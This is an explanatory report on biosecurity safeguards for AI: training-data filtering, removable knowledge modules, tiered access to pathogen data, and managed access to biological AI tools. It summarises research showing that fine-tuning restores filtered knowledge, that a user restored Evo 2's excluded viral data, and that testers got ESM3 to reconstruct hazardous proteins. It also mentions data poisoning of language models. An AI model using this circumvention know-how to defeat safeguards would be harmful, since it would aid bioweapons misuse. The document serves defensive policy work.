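Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the removed subject, despite the worry that a model might have to know about a danger to recognise and refuse such questions. After refusal training, token-filtered models declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Document-filtered models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one field of medicine from another, so it would be hard to train them to refuse some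 questions within the removed subject and answer others.

These classifiers all look for text about a hazardous subject, which is not quite the same as text that improves a model's abilities in that subject. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes a more direct approach. Researchers fine-tuned one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on mostly hazardous-topic text and estimated how much each token contributed to its performance on biosecurity questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates increased the model's error on the questions 21 times as much as filtering at random. However, random filtering is a weak baseline, and the test covered fine-tuning, which involves far less text than pre-training.

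Developers can also use the removed documents in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data, again using medicine as the stand-in. Every 50 training steps, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed text. They then measured how much medical text the model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01% of the amount used in pre-training.

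Document filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models withstood training on 300 million tokens. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions. The models also differed in size and training, so neither figure is a general estimate of how long a filter's protection lasts.

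### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering withholds hazardous knowledge from everyone, including people who work on vaccines and other defences. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but this would roughly double the largest cost of development. Researchers are therefore trying to train a single model that stores this knowledge in parts the developer can remove.

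Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the model's parameters for the hazardous subject. During training, documents labeled hazardous can change only the reserved parameters. Documents labeled as safe train the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters, and documents with no clear label can change all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

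Researchers tested this method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At any given level of general knowledge, the model contained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, but it learned everything else about 6% more slowly. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data.

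The method's main advantage is that it still works when some documents on a subject are left unlabelled by mistake. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in the subject, those documents mostly change the same parameters. In a separate test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model was only about as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

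Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language to an 800-million-parameter model. The developer can switch on any combination, so a virologist could get the virology module without the nuclear one. A single training run gave results close to those of five models, each trained on differently filtered data.

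When half the training data had no labels, the modules removed more knowledge than filtering did. With a module switched off, the model was as good at that subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Much of the knowledge was still there even with the modules, so accurate labels remain important.

Roland and colleagues found that the modules remained about as effective as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although they trained each of the largest models only once. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that produces a chatbot. They also warn that developers may not want the extra complexity, and that some dangerous abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them.

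### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use information that was missing from its training data if that information is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data did well when the relevant summary came with the question, as it might if a user pasted it in or a search tool found it. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

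O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text with a search tool could also read it without AI. This argument is good when the text contains simple facts, but weaker when it is a technical paper that a beginner can't follow, because the AI's explanation is then the useful part.

For hosted models, this weakness has some advantages. A developer could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives safety classifiers more to detect.

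A model might also work out what the filter removed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may combine harmless facts from different fields into something dangerous. Models can also learn a surprising amount from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

So far, larger models have not been better at making up for knowledge filtered out of their training data. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. Rathi and Radford caution that this could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful in a prompt.

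Filtering will probably also make a model less useful to people who defend against these weapons. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. They found that a developer could teach a filtered model the missing material fairly efficiently, though they expect this to remain expensive for an attacker. Shilov and colleagues are less sure this would work well, citing evidence that knowledge added after pre-training may be less effective than knowledge present from the start. If so, defenders would need a model that learned the material during pre-training, which is a reason to prefer removable modules.

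### Do the largest developers filter?

The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading systems. Anthropic describes its test model only as medium-sized. The trend so far is encouraging, but Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning that gives reason to doubt it will continue. In data poisoning, someone plants malicious documents in a training set. The number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly the same as models grew. If hazardous documents work the same way, a larger training set needs a more accurate filter, because the same error rate lets more of them through.

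Several leading developers say they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found public mentions of filtering by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2025, but none of these companies gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it had checked the results. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), says the company reused an existing CBRN filter to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

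Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly afford such work but hide the details of their training data. She attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright concerns. The Frontier Model Forum says developers currently rely more on safeguards they add after release, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

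AI safety researchers have proposed that developers share their training-data filters. This should be easier than most cooperation between competitors, because a filter is simple to pass on and no company gains commercially from training on weapons protocols. Sharing could especially help smaller developers of open-weight models, who have few other protections once they release a model. But any weakness in a shared filter, such as working well only in English, would affect every model that relied on it.

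Developers would also have to decide how much to publish, since a detailed filter shows people what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but, as a precaution, withheld their dataset of filtered documents. The original documents remain available for others to train on unless their holders restrict access.

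## Which biological data should be restricted?

Filtering protects only the models whose developers choose to filter, and many groups can afford to build biological AI tools without it. To address this, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposed that governments and research funders restrict access to "a narrow set of pathogen data" and keep almost everything else open. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorted such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), each with its own controls.

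Experiments show that a biological model trained without viral data is worse at predicting viruses. It is less clear whether anyone can identify the dangerous data precisely enough to spare useful research, or how much difference new restrictions would make when so much data is already public.

### Why control the data?

A language model can learn facts about viruses from textbooks, news stories and patents. A biological AI tool has fewer sources because it is usually trained only on sequences, structures or laboratory measurements. If those data include nothing similar to a given virus, the tool has to extrapolate from other organisms.

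Good data are also scarcer than a model's other ingredients. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that computing power and coding skills are now widely available, while biological data take money and expertise to produce. Yet most of the existing data are free to download. The most widely used network of public sequence databases allows anonymous downloads and has almost no governance, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the proposal's senior author, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access to high-risk data, but that nobody should post them where no one can track the downloads.

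Pannu gives another reason in *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Academic biologists routinely share models and build on each other's, and she and her co-authors thought it would be very hard to secure that whole system. If the most sensitive data were harder to get, developers could release more models openly, because fewer of the people who downloaded them would have the data needed to make them dangerous.

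### What happened when developers left viruses out

Some developers have already excluded viral data voluntarily. EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of the model's open version. Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants.

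Both models did poorly on viruses after this data was excluded. The evidence is clearer for ESM3 because its developers also trained a version that included the viral proteins. The open version, which lacked them, was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and nearly as good with other proteins. Evo 2's developers describe its attempts at proteins from disease-causing viruses as "effectively random" in *Evo 2*, an update from the Arc Institute, which led the project. However, nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so it isn't known how well the model would have done with the missing data.

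These exclusions have not lasted well. Within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had put the pathogen data back and released the resulting model, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this weakness experimentally.

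In a more thorough test, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*) trained protein models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about the same on others. The gap on viral proteins also widened as the models grew. At predicting the effects of mutations in these proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

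But the filtered models recovered nearly all their lost performance once the researchers trained them on the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

One result is encouraging for data controls. Removing only some families of viruses from the training data made the model worse mainly at those families. Training on the other viruses evidently did not make up for the missing ones, so someone without the restricted data might not be able to fill the gap. However, the experiment used only one type of model, with one training run for each version, and it measured how well the models predict proteins, which is only a proxy for their ability to help cause harm.

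Much of this evidence comes from people who favour restricting data. Maiwald, Black and Pannu all co-wrote the companion paper, and Pannu also worked on Evo 2. But the ESM3 comparison came from a different team and supports the same conclusion.

### From Asilomar to five data levels

The proposal came out of a meeting about the history of biosafety. In 1975, scientists gathered at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Their statement became the basis for US research guidelines and influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use to match precautions to hazards.

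After a 50th-anniversary summit in February 2025, participants spent three months drafting and endorsing 27 short statements, called entreaties, instead of agreeing on a single one. Each entreaty needed the support of at least a tenth of those attending. More than 100 researchers endorsed one to prevent the use of AI for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development". They suggested tiers of access modelled on biosafety levels, but warned that tiers would not be enough without other measures, such as checking users' credentials.

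This group of more than 100 endorsed only the earlier appeal, which called for data controls in general. A much smaller group developed the new framework and its five levels. Axios incorrectly reported that the larger group had endorsed the framework.

Bloomfield and colleagues assign data to levels according to how much they expect the data to help an AI model gain a dangerous ability. They take their idea of a dangerous ability from *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), which draws on decades of debate over risky laboratory research. One such ability is predicting which variants of a pandemic pathogen would spread more easily. The level does not depend on how dangerous a sample is to handle, so BDL-3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

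| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Condition for access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registration and a basic check of the user | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals, such as the range of species a virus infects | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
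| BDL-3 | Traits that matter for disease in humans, such as how easily a virus spreads | Approval of the particular use | Secure workspace, decoy records, real-time risk scoring |
| BDL-4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance | Secure workspace with further identity checks and full records of data handling |

Each level also includes the controls of the levels below it. Several of these controls need more work. For example, hidden marks in data don't reliably survive editing, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep data permanently hidden from a researcher who is computing with them.

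Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0, but stresses that nobody has comprehensive figures and that little is known about what private companies produce. She expects the rules for the top two levels to affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. All the restricted levels concern viruses, which fits the authors' focus on pandemics but leaves out other threats. For instance, the toxin research in two of Anthropic's published cases seems to fall outside the scheme.

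The restrictions would cover only newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would turn the broad levels into specific rules and revise them regularly. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review that classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most concerning types of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

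Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover privately funded scientists too, since much of US biosafety policy applies only to institutions that take government money. They also want an arbiter separate from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, because they doubt a funder can objectively judge the risks of its own projects. But they would accept interim rules from the NIH if Congress is slow to act.

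### How a researcher would get access

Health researchers already work with sensitive records under similar arrangements. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic's commentary on the proposal, names two as the proposal's main precedents: All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers, and OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records in England.

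The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how researchers get access to All of Us. The researcher's institution first signs a contract taking responsibility for its users, as 1,038 institutions had done by December 2024. The researcher then takes training courses, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. For each new study, they open an online workspace and publish a description of the work. They can analyse the data there but can't take individual records out. Whole genomes and other more sensitive data are in a higher access tier.

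All of Us mainly vets the person seeking access, so it doesn't have to review every request. For an older NIH database, a committee made up entirely of federal employees reviewed each request, and many researchers disliked being left out of the decisions.

OpenSAFELY keeps researchers further from the data. They write their analysis as code and send it to the platform, which runs it on the records without letting the researchers see them.

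Bloomfield and colleagues would combine these features in trusted research environments for the upper data levels. A virologist would apply with a stated purpose, and the host would verify the applicant's identity and institution. The virologist would then work on isolated computers that log user activity, and a reviewer would check the results before they left the environment. Researchers who trained a model on high-hazard data would have to leave its weights there, since publishing them would defeat the purpose of restricting the data. Pannu thinks universities and research collaborations should run these environments to government standards, because researchers have been unhappy with some government-built ones.

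The precedents don't show that keeping data in a secure environment would work for AI. All of Us does not let researchers use its data to train outside models, and a model built in its workspace has to stay there. The National Academies therefore suggest that the program may be a poor example for governing training data. A secure environment for biological AI would also need far more computing power than one for health statistics. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

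### Can anyone tell which data are dangerous?

A neural network's predictions are very hard to trace back to particular features of its training data. So a National Academies committee had already concluded that nobody can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would stop a model from making harmful predictions, such as what makes a virus more virulent, while preserving related useful ones, such as whether a virus-based vaccine is harmless. The main alternative would be to exclude "large swaths of data", which the committee considered impractical and more likely to hinder research.

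The data levels restrict whole types of data, so they don't depend on finding individual dangerous data points. Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence that these types can be small. In one of their larger models, removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses, about 0.1% of the training entries, reduced performance on viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as removing 4.8% of the entries did. Neither exclusion reduced performance much outside virology.

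This only partly answers the National Academies, whose example is about separating good from bad uses within virology. A model that predicts viral proteins badly will probably be less useful for designing both vaccines and weapons. The levels deal with this by giving vetted researchers access to the data, so they depend heavily on good vetting.

The other difficulty is that the best evidence comes from published tests that removed viral sequences, while the proposal's tightest restrictions focus on functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour. Pannu and her co-authors expect functional data to matter more, because biology is so complex that sequences alone should reveal little about how a virus spreads or causes disease. But they describe this as an assumption and note that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone.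 They say their framework will need revision if future models can learn enough from sequences.

Some experts also doubt that withholding pathogen data would prevent much. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, cites the argument that many design methods rely on unrelated or widely accessible data. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested, however, did need data from the relevant viruses. Nobody has shown that the same is true of every kind of biological tool.

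Pannu thinks it is worth preparing for the worst cases without knowing when or whether they will happen, because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. She adds that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky and have to guess what to exclude. The framework could improve on guessing even if parts of it are wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses and ask for systematic tests of what happens when developers include or exclude each type of data.

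### Copies already in circulation

Restrictions do not affect copies of data that people have already downloaded. Pannu says that removing existing data from the internet would be impossible and probably not worth the effort. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, also calls removal "likely to be futile" and adds that it could harm public health systems that depend on the data.

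Both reply that the most important data don't exist yet. Biologists have enormous collections of raw sequences but relatively few systematic measurements of what those sequences do. Governments and foundations are now paying for more of these measurements. Pannu mentions the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on large scientific datasets, and a commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to spend billions on data. If these efforts produce much better training data on dangerous viruses, their funders could impose controls before anyone publishes the data.

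This is a good argument for the upper levels, where much of the valuable data may not have been produced yet. It is weaker for BDL-1, because a developer who can't get new viral sequences can still train on the many that are already public. The proposal would therefore do little to stop the kind of fine-tuning that has already weakened Evo 2's safeguard. Yassif also thinks it is unresolved how broad the controls must be and whether restricting data linked to human pathogens will be enough.

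### The cost to vaccines and surveillance

The World Health Organization (WHO) considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics and for tracking drug resistance. BDL-1 could affect this work because its definition appears to include new sequences from routine virus monitoring. The controls at that level are light, but they would end anonymous downloads.

The upper levels could cause more serious delays. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic as the earlier commentary, applies the proposal to the start of the pandemic. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters cells, and some of their results might have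 counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Vaccine companies were using such data to choose candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend lifting restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. But an expert panel would have had to make that decision in January 2020, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not even have met. The commentary supports the framework overall and asks for an exception that takes effect without long deliberation. An automatic trigger might help, although someone would still have to decide what sets it off.

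An emergency exception also wouldn't help with research done before the emergency. Pannu points out that the designers of the COVID-19 vaccines knew which viral protein to target from years of research on the related virus that causes SARS. Under the proposal, vetted scientists could still do such work between outbreaks, but they would depend on how quickly ordinary requests were approved.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. Their proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and appeals to prevent these problems. *Virologist Opinions*, a 2025 paper on the governance of AI and dual-use research, warns more generally that poorly designed rules could hold back useful work without meaningfully reducing the risk.

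Controls could also make some data easier to use. Biological data are scattered across databases with incompatible formats and access rules. A policy memo from EBRC (2026), a US engineering biology consortium, recommends connecting federal databases through a single managed-access system with one common user agreement. Scientists could then use data from many sources without negotiating access to each one, and sensitive data would stay protected. US policy is already moving towards pooling data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* stresses how important biological data are for AI, and the National Academies want agencies to create more public datasets. Adding controls while building these systems would probably be easier than adding them later.

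### Who would be shut out?

Access rules that depend on accredited institutions favour scientists who already work at one. A researcher at a small public health laboratory in a poor country may have more trouble qualifying than one at a large American university, even if the data came from an outbreak in the poor country.

Countries already disagree about who should benefit from pathogen data. *When science meets sovereignty* (Strobeyko, 2026) describes how a growing number of states have used national laws to claim control over genetic sequences from pathogens, because there are no agreed international rules. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) attributes the loss of trust needed for rapid sharing to strategic rivalry. If the United States introduced security checks now, other governments could easily see them as another way to keep data from competitors.

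Wellcome, a British health research foundation, notes that full openness can speed up discovery but can also reinforce inequality, presumably because well-equipped laboratories are best placed to exploit free data. Security concerns also extend beyond the United States. WHO members have been negotiating a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines. In February 2026, an international coalition of scientists and civil society groups warned of serious biosecurity gaps in how that system would handle sequences from highly infectious pathogens, according to Third World Network's *WHO* (2026).

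Pannu thinks data controls are in every country's interest. She argues that governments have little use for a pandemic virus as a weapon, because it can't be aimed and would threaten their own people. She also argues that China has as much reason as the United States to keep such a virus away from terrorists. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that countries can agree on rules for sharing data. They acknowledge that, in the long run, their framework can work only if all nations with significant biological research adopt similar rules.

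An American system could still achieve a good deal before then. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a Lawfare podcast episode with Pannu and Bloomfield, argues that the US should lead because American laboratories generate most of the data in the upper levels. For the same reason, American institutions would decide which foreign scientists may use those data.

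## How are biological AI tools guarded?

Most biological AI tools have no documented safeguards. Controls on new data would do little about the more than 1,100 tools that already exist, so biosecurity specialists are also looking for ways to protect the tools themselves. Their main proposal is managed access, giving a tool only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a detailed version. This approach gives the most protection when a tool stays on its developer's computers, but very few tools are available only that way.

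### Why chatbot safeguards don't carry over

A sequence tool can't refuse a harmful request the way a chatbot can, because a vaccine designer and a would-be attacker might enter the same protein or stretch of DNA. Even when a chatbot writes the sequences, refusals are an unreliable guide to risk. In one benchmark that Chan and colleagues cite, a language model's tendency to refuse was a poor predictor of how risky its protein sequences were.

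Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, the vast majority of them produced by universities. The people who built a tool may leave the university within a few years, and university groups rarely have staff to vet users. Even the largest training runs for biology models use about a hundredth as much computation as those for leading language models, so controls on advanced chips do little to restrict them.

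Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of the models. But withholding the weights may not protect a model much if its training data and code are public. Carter and Butchello note that a competent user with both can train an equivalent model if they can afford the computing power. Developers released the training data for about 46% of their models and the training code for 28%. Only 3.8% of the models were available solely through a hosted service.

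### How common are safeguards?

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, surveyed more than 360 models in 2025 and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguard, counting data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access. People usually quote this figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 3% of 375 tools, which probably comes from the same survey and is not a second confirmation.

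In Epoch AI's larger update, 3.2% of models have safeguards, but this figure includes leading language models, nearly all of which have them. Among the other models, the share is 1.4%, or fewer than 20 tools. About two-thirds of these tools had some form of safety training after their main training, and about a third had filtered training data. Only 6%, apparently a single tool, filtered requests or outputs during use.

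These counts could be somewhat low. A language model extracted most of the information from published papers, and staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Those checks should have removed false positives, but the survey would still miss safeguards that developers never wrote about. It also has little information on tools that drug companies keep private.

A documented safeguard may not work. Chan and colleagues report that testers got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts, despite its filtered training data.

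A tool that cannot contribute to a weapon doesn't need a safeguard, so it is more useful to ask how many dangerous tools are unprotected. For *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria 2026), RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the tools of most concern. They collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, and picked 57 for detailed assessment. They scored each one on its potential for misuse and on how mature and available it was.

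RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the category of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Because the assessors deliberately chose advanced tools, the 23% rated Red is weak evidence of how common such tools are among biological tools in general.

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, partly because the index rates tools as riskier if they are easier to get. More tellingly, Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, so developers were evidently not doing more to restrict access to the more dangerous tools. Villalobos and Atanasov found more safeguards on the most capable models, but a model can be very capable in general without being especially useful for weapons.

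The open tools are not necessarily enough to build a weapon yet. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Guerra was more concerned about open tools, including those from universities, than about proprietary tools that drug companies already restrict.

### How NTI's framework would work

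Carter and Butchello developed their framework through interviews with developers, funders and other experts, followed by a workshop in September 2025. A user's access depends on the tool's risk level and on whether the user wants the full model or only a hosted version:

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who can get the full model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
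| 2. Low | A broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | A model that designs new variants of one common gene-therapy virus | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

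At levels 2 to 4, the hosted version has the entry requirements of the level below, because the host keeps control of the tool.

Developers would choose the level themselves, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. They would compare the tool with a list of misuse scenarios for its category, then consider three things that could justify a higher level: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many organisms.

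The second level looks like the weak point. Anyone with a suitable affiliation could download a low-risk model, and the fine-tuning of Evo 2 showed that such a model could be made more dangerous. A host that offers fine-tuning as a service could at least monitor it, as Carter and Butchello recommend.

### A vaccine group applies

Suppose a university group is designing a vaccine against a respiratory virus and wants one tool from each level. The checks in this example are the ones Carter and Butchello suggest.

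The group can download the level 1 tool anonymously and use the hosted version of the level 2 tool straight away. To download the full level 2 model, they must register and pass an automated check of an email address or phone number, and the developer must confirm that they belong to the university. An institutional email address may be enough. The licence lets them share the model only with people who meet the same criteria.

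For the level 3 tool, simple registration gives users access only to the hosted version. Before giving them the full model, the developer talks to them by phone or video, or checks a government-issued ID. The developer also looks for evidence that they are working scientists, such as publications or conference talks, and asks why they need the tool. They may have to complete a training course on preventing misuse, if a suitable one exists.

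The level 4 tool requires all of this even for the hosted version. To get the full model, the group must document the vaccine project, perhaps with a grant award or evidence that the university supports and oversees the work. The developer might also contact someone else at the university who knows the plans. At levels 3 and 4, the licence forbids further sharing. A cautious developer could also let the group run the full model on a protected server but not download it.

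The host continues to monitor the group's use of the tool after granting access. A sudden rise in the number of queries could lead to more identity checks, and a request involving a high-risk pathogen could raise a flag. Vaccine researchers might raise such flags during ordinary work, so the host would need someone who can tell legitimate research from possible misuse.

The checks are modelled on those of companies that make DNA to order. When a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen or toxin, these companies often request signed approval from a biosafety officer, which goes further than NTI's highest level. Carter and Butchello consider lighter checks reasonable for software because it supplies no physical material. They would add oversight for tools that connect to laboratory robots.

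Some companies already restrict access to their biological AI tools, partly for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a hosted version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

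### What the checks can miss, and whom they could exclude

A grant and a university post show that someone is a scientist with a project, but reveal much less about what they intend to do with the results. The users in Anthropic's five published cases were working scientists, and some might well have passed such checks. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether language models refuse the right biology questions, lists further problems with verified access: people can share or fake credentials, and institutions differ in how well they can monitor their researchers. Vetting is still useful against people with no scientific background, and it gives the host a name to investigate if something looks wrong.

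Now suppose the vaccine group works at a new, little-known institute in a poor country, with few publications and no large grants. Its members could be doing the same work but have much more trouble proving it. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions. Their guidance therefore allows a reasonable explanation where the usual evidence is missing. Several of the people they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human to make the decision instead of an automated system. This would be fairer, but it would cost more and give individual reviewers a good deal of discretion.

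Managed access could also help poorly funded laboratories. A free download is of little use to a laboratory without the computers to run it or the expertise to set it up. A hosted tool with a simple interface requires neither, so such a laboratory might gain more from a free hosted version than it loses by having to register. This works only if somebody pays for the hosting and keeps it free.

Foreign scientists also have to trust the host. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to run such a service. However, some researchers abroad may be unable or unwilling to use a US government platform, and one interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. An international funder might be a better host. The Coalition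 for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccine development, has already committed to a platform that provides equitable access to its own AI tools.

Small developers have fewer options. One small international organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly pay lawyers to write the data agreements. Researchers also have to publish, and most scientific journals require open data and tools. Several interviewees had negotiated with journals over what they could withhold. Carter and Butchello suggest that a shared platform could give peer reviewers the full model without releasing it to everyone. They also want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly.

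### Checks before release and during use

A developer needs to know what a tool can do to choose a sensible access level. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of models, and 60% of those were leading language models. The rest were about a dozen specialised tools, including Evo 2. A similarly small share of developers had tested whether their model could perform a risky task.

Most academic groups lack the expertise for a full risk assessment, which requires knowledge of how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck. RAND is developing a calculator for developers that would estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the model's features and release plans. RAND says the result will not certify that a model is safe. Carter and Butchello want developers to consider the risk before training, while they can still change the data or plan for a hosted release.

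Chan and colleagues warn that a model can do well on some sequence benchmarks by picking up simple statistical patterns, such as sequence length. A model with a high score may therefore have learned less about biology than the score suggests, so evaluators need to check whether it still scores well when they control for these patterns.

The host of a biological AI tool can screen what people enter and what the tool returns. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compared proposed protections by feasibility and likely impact, and included such screening among its seven priorities. Screening usually compares a sequence with known hazards. This works less well on AI designs, which can look quite different from any natural sequence and still have the same function. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend screening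 for biological function as well as similarity, though screening for function is much harder.

Logs let the host investigate later, but only if someone reads them. Dettman and colleagues also want DNA synthesis companies to check a design's records before making it. Researchers are developing hidden marks to identify AI-generated sequences, but Chan and colleagues note that the marks have been tested only on computers. It is unclear how well the marks survive or whether they interfere with the biology.

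*BioFirewall* (2026) presents software that combines several of these ideas. It scores each design for risk, then uses the score and the user's access level to decide what the user can see. It withholds the most dangerous designs from everyone. It also signs a record of each decision and looks for suspicious patterns across a whole session. The software is evidence that developers can build NTI's proposed protections, but it is not yet a working access control system. Somebody else has to verify the users, the default signing key is meant for development, and the session monitor may miss new ways of disguising a request.

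### When an AI agent runs the tool

Biological tools are often hard to use, which has probably deterred many people. A user may need to choose among dozens of programs, prepare the data correctly and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could do much of this for a beginner, and could help experts by combining several tools in one project.

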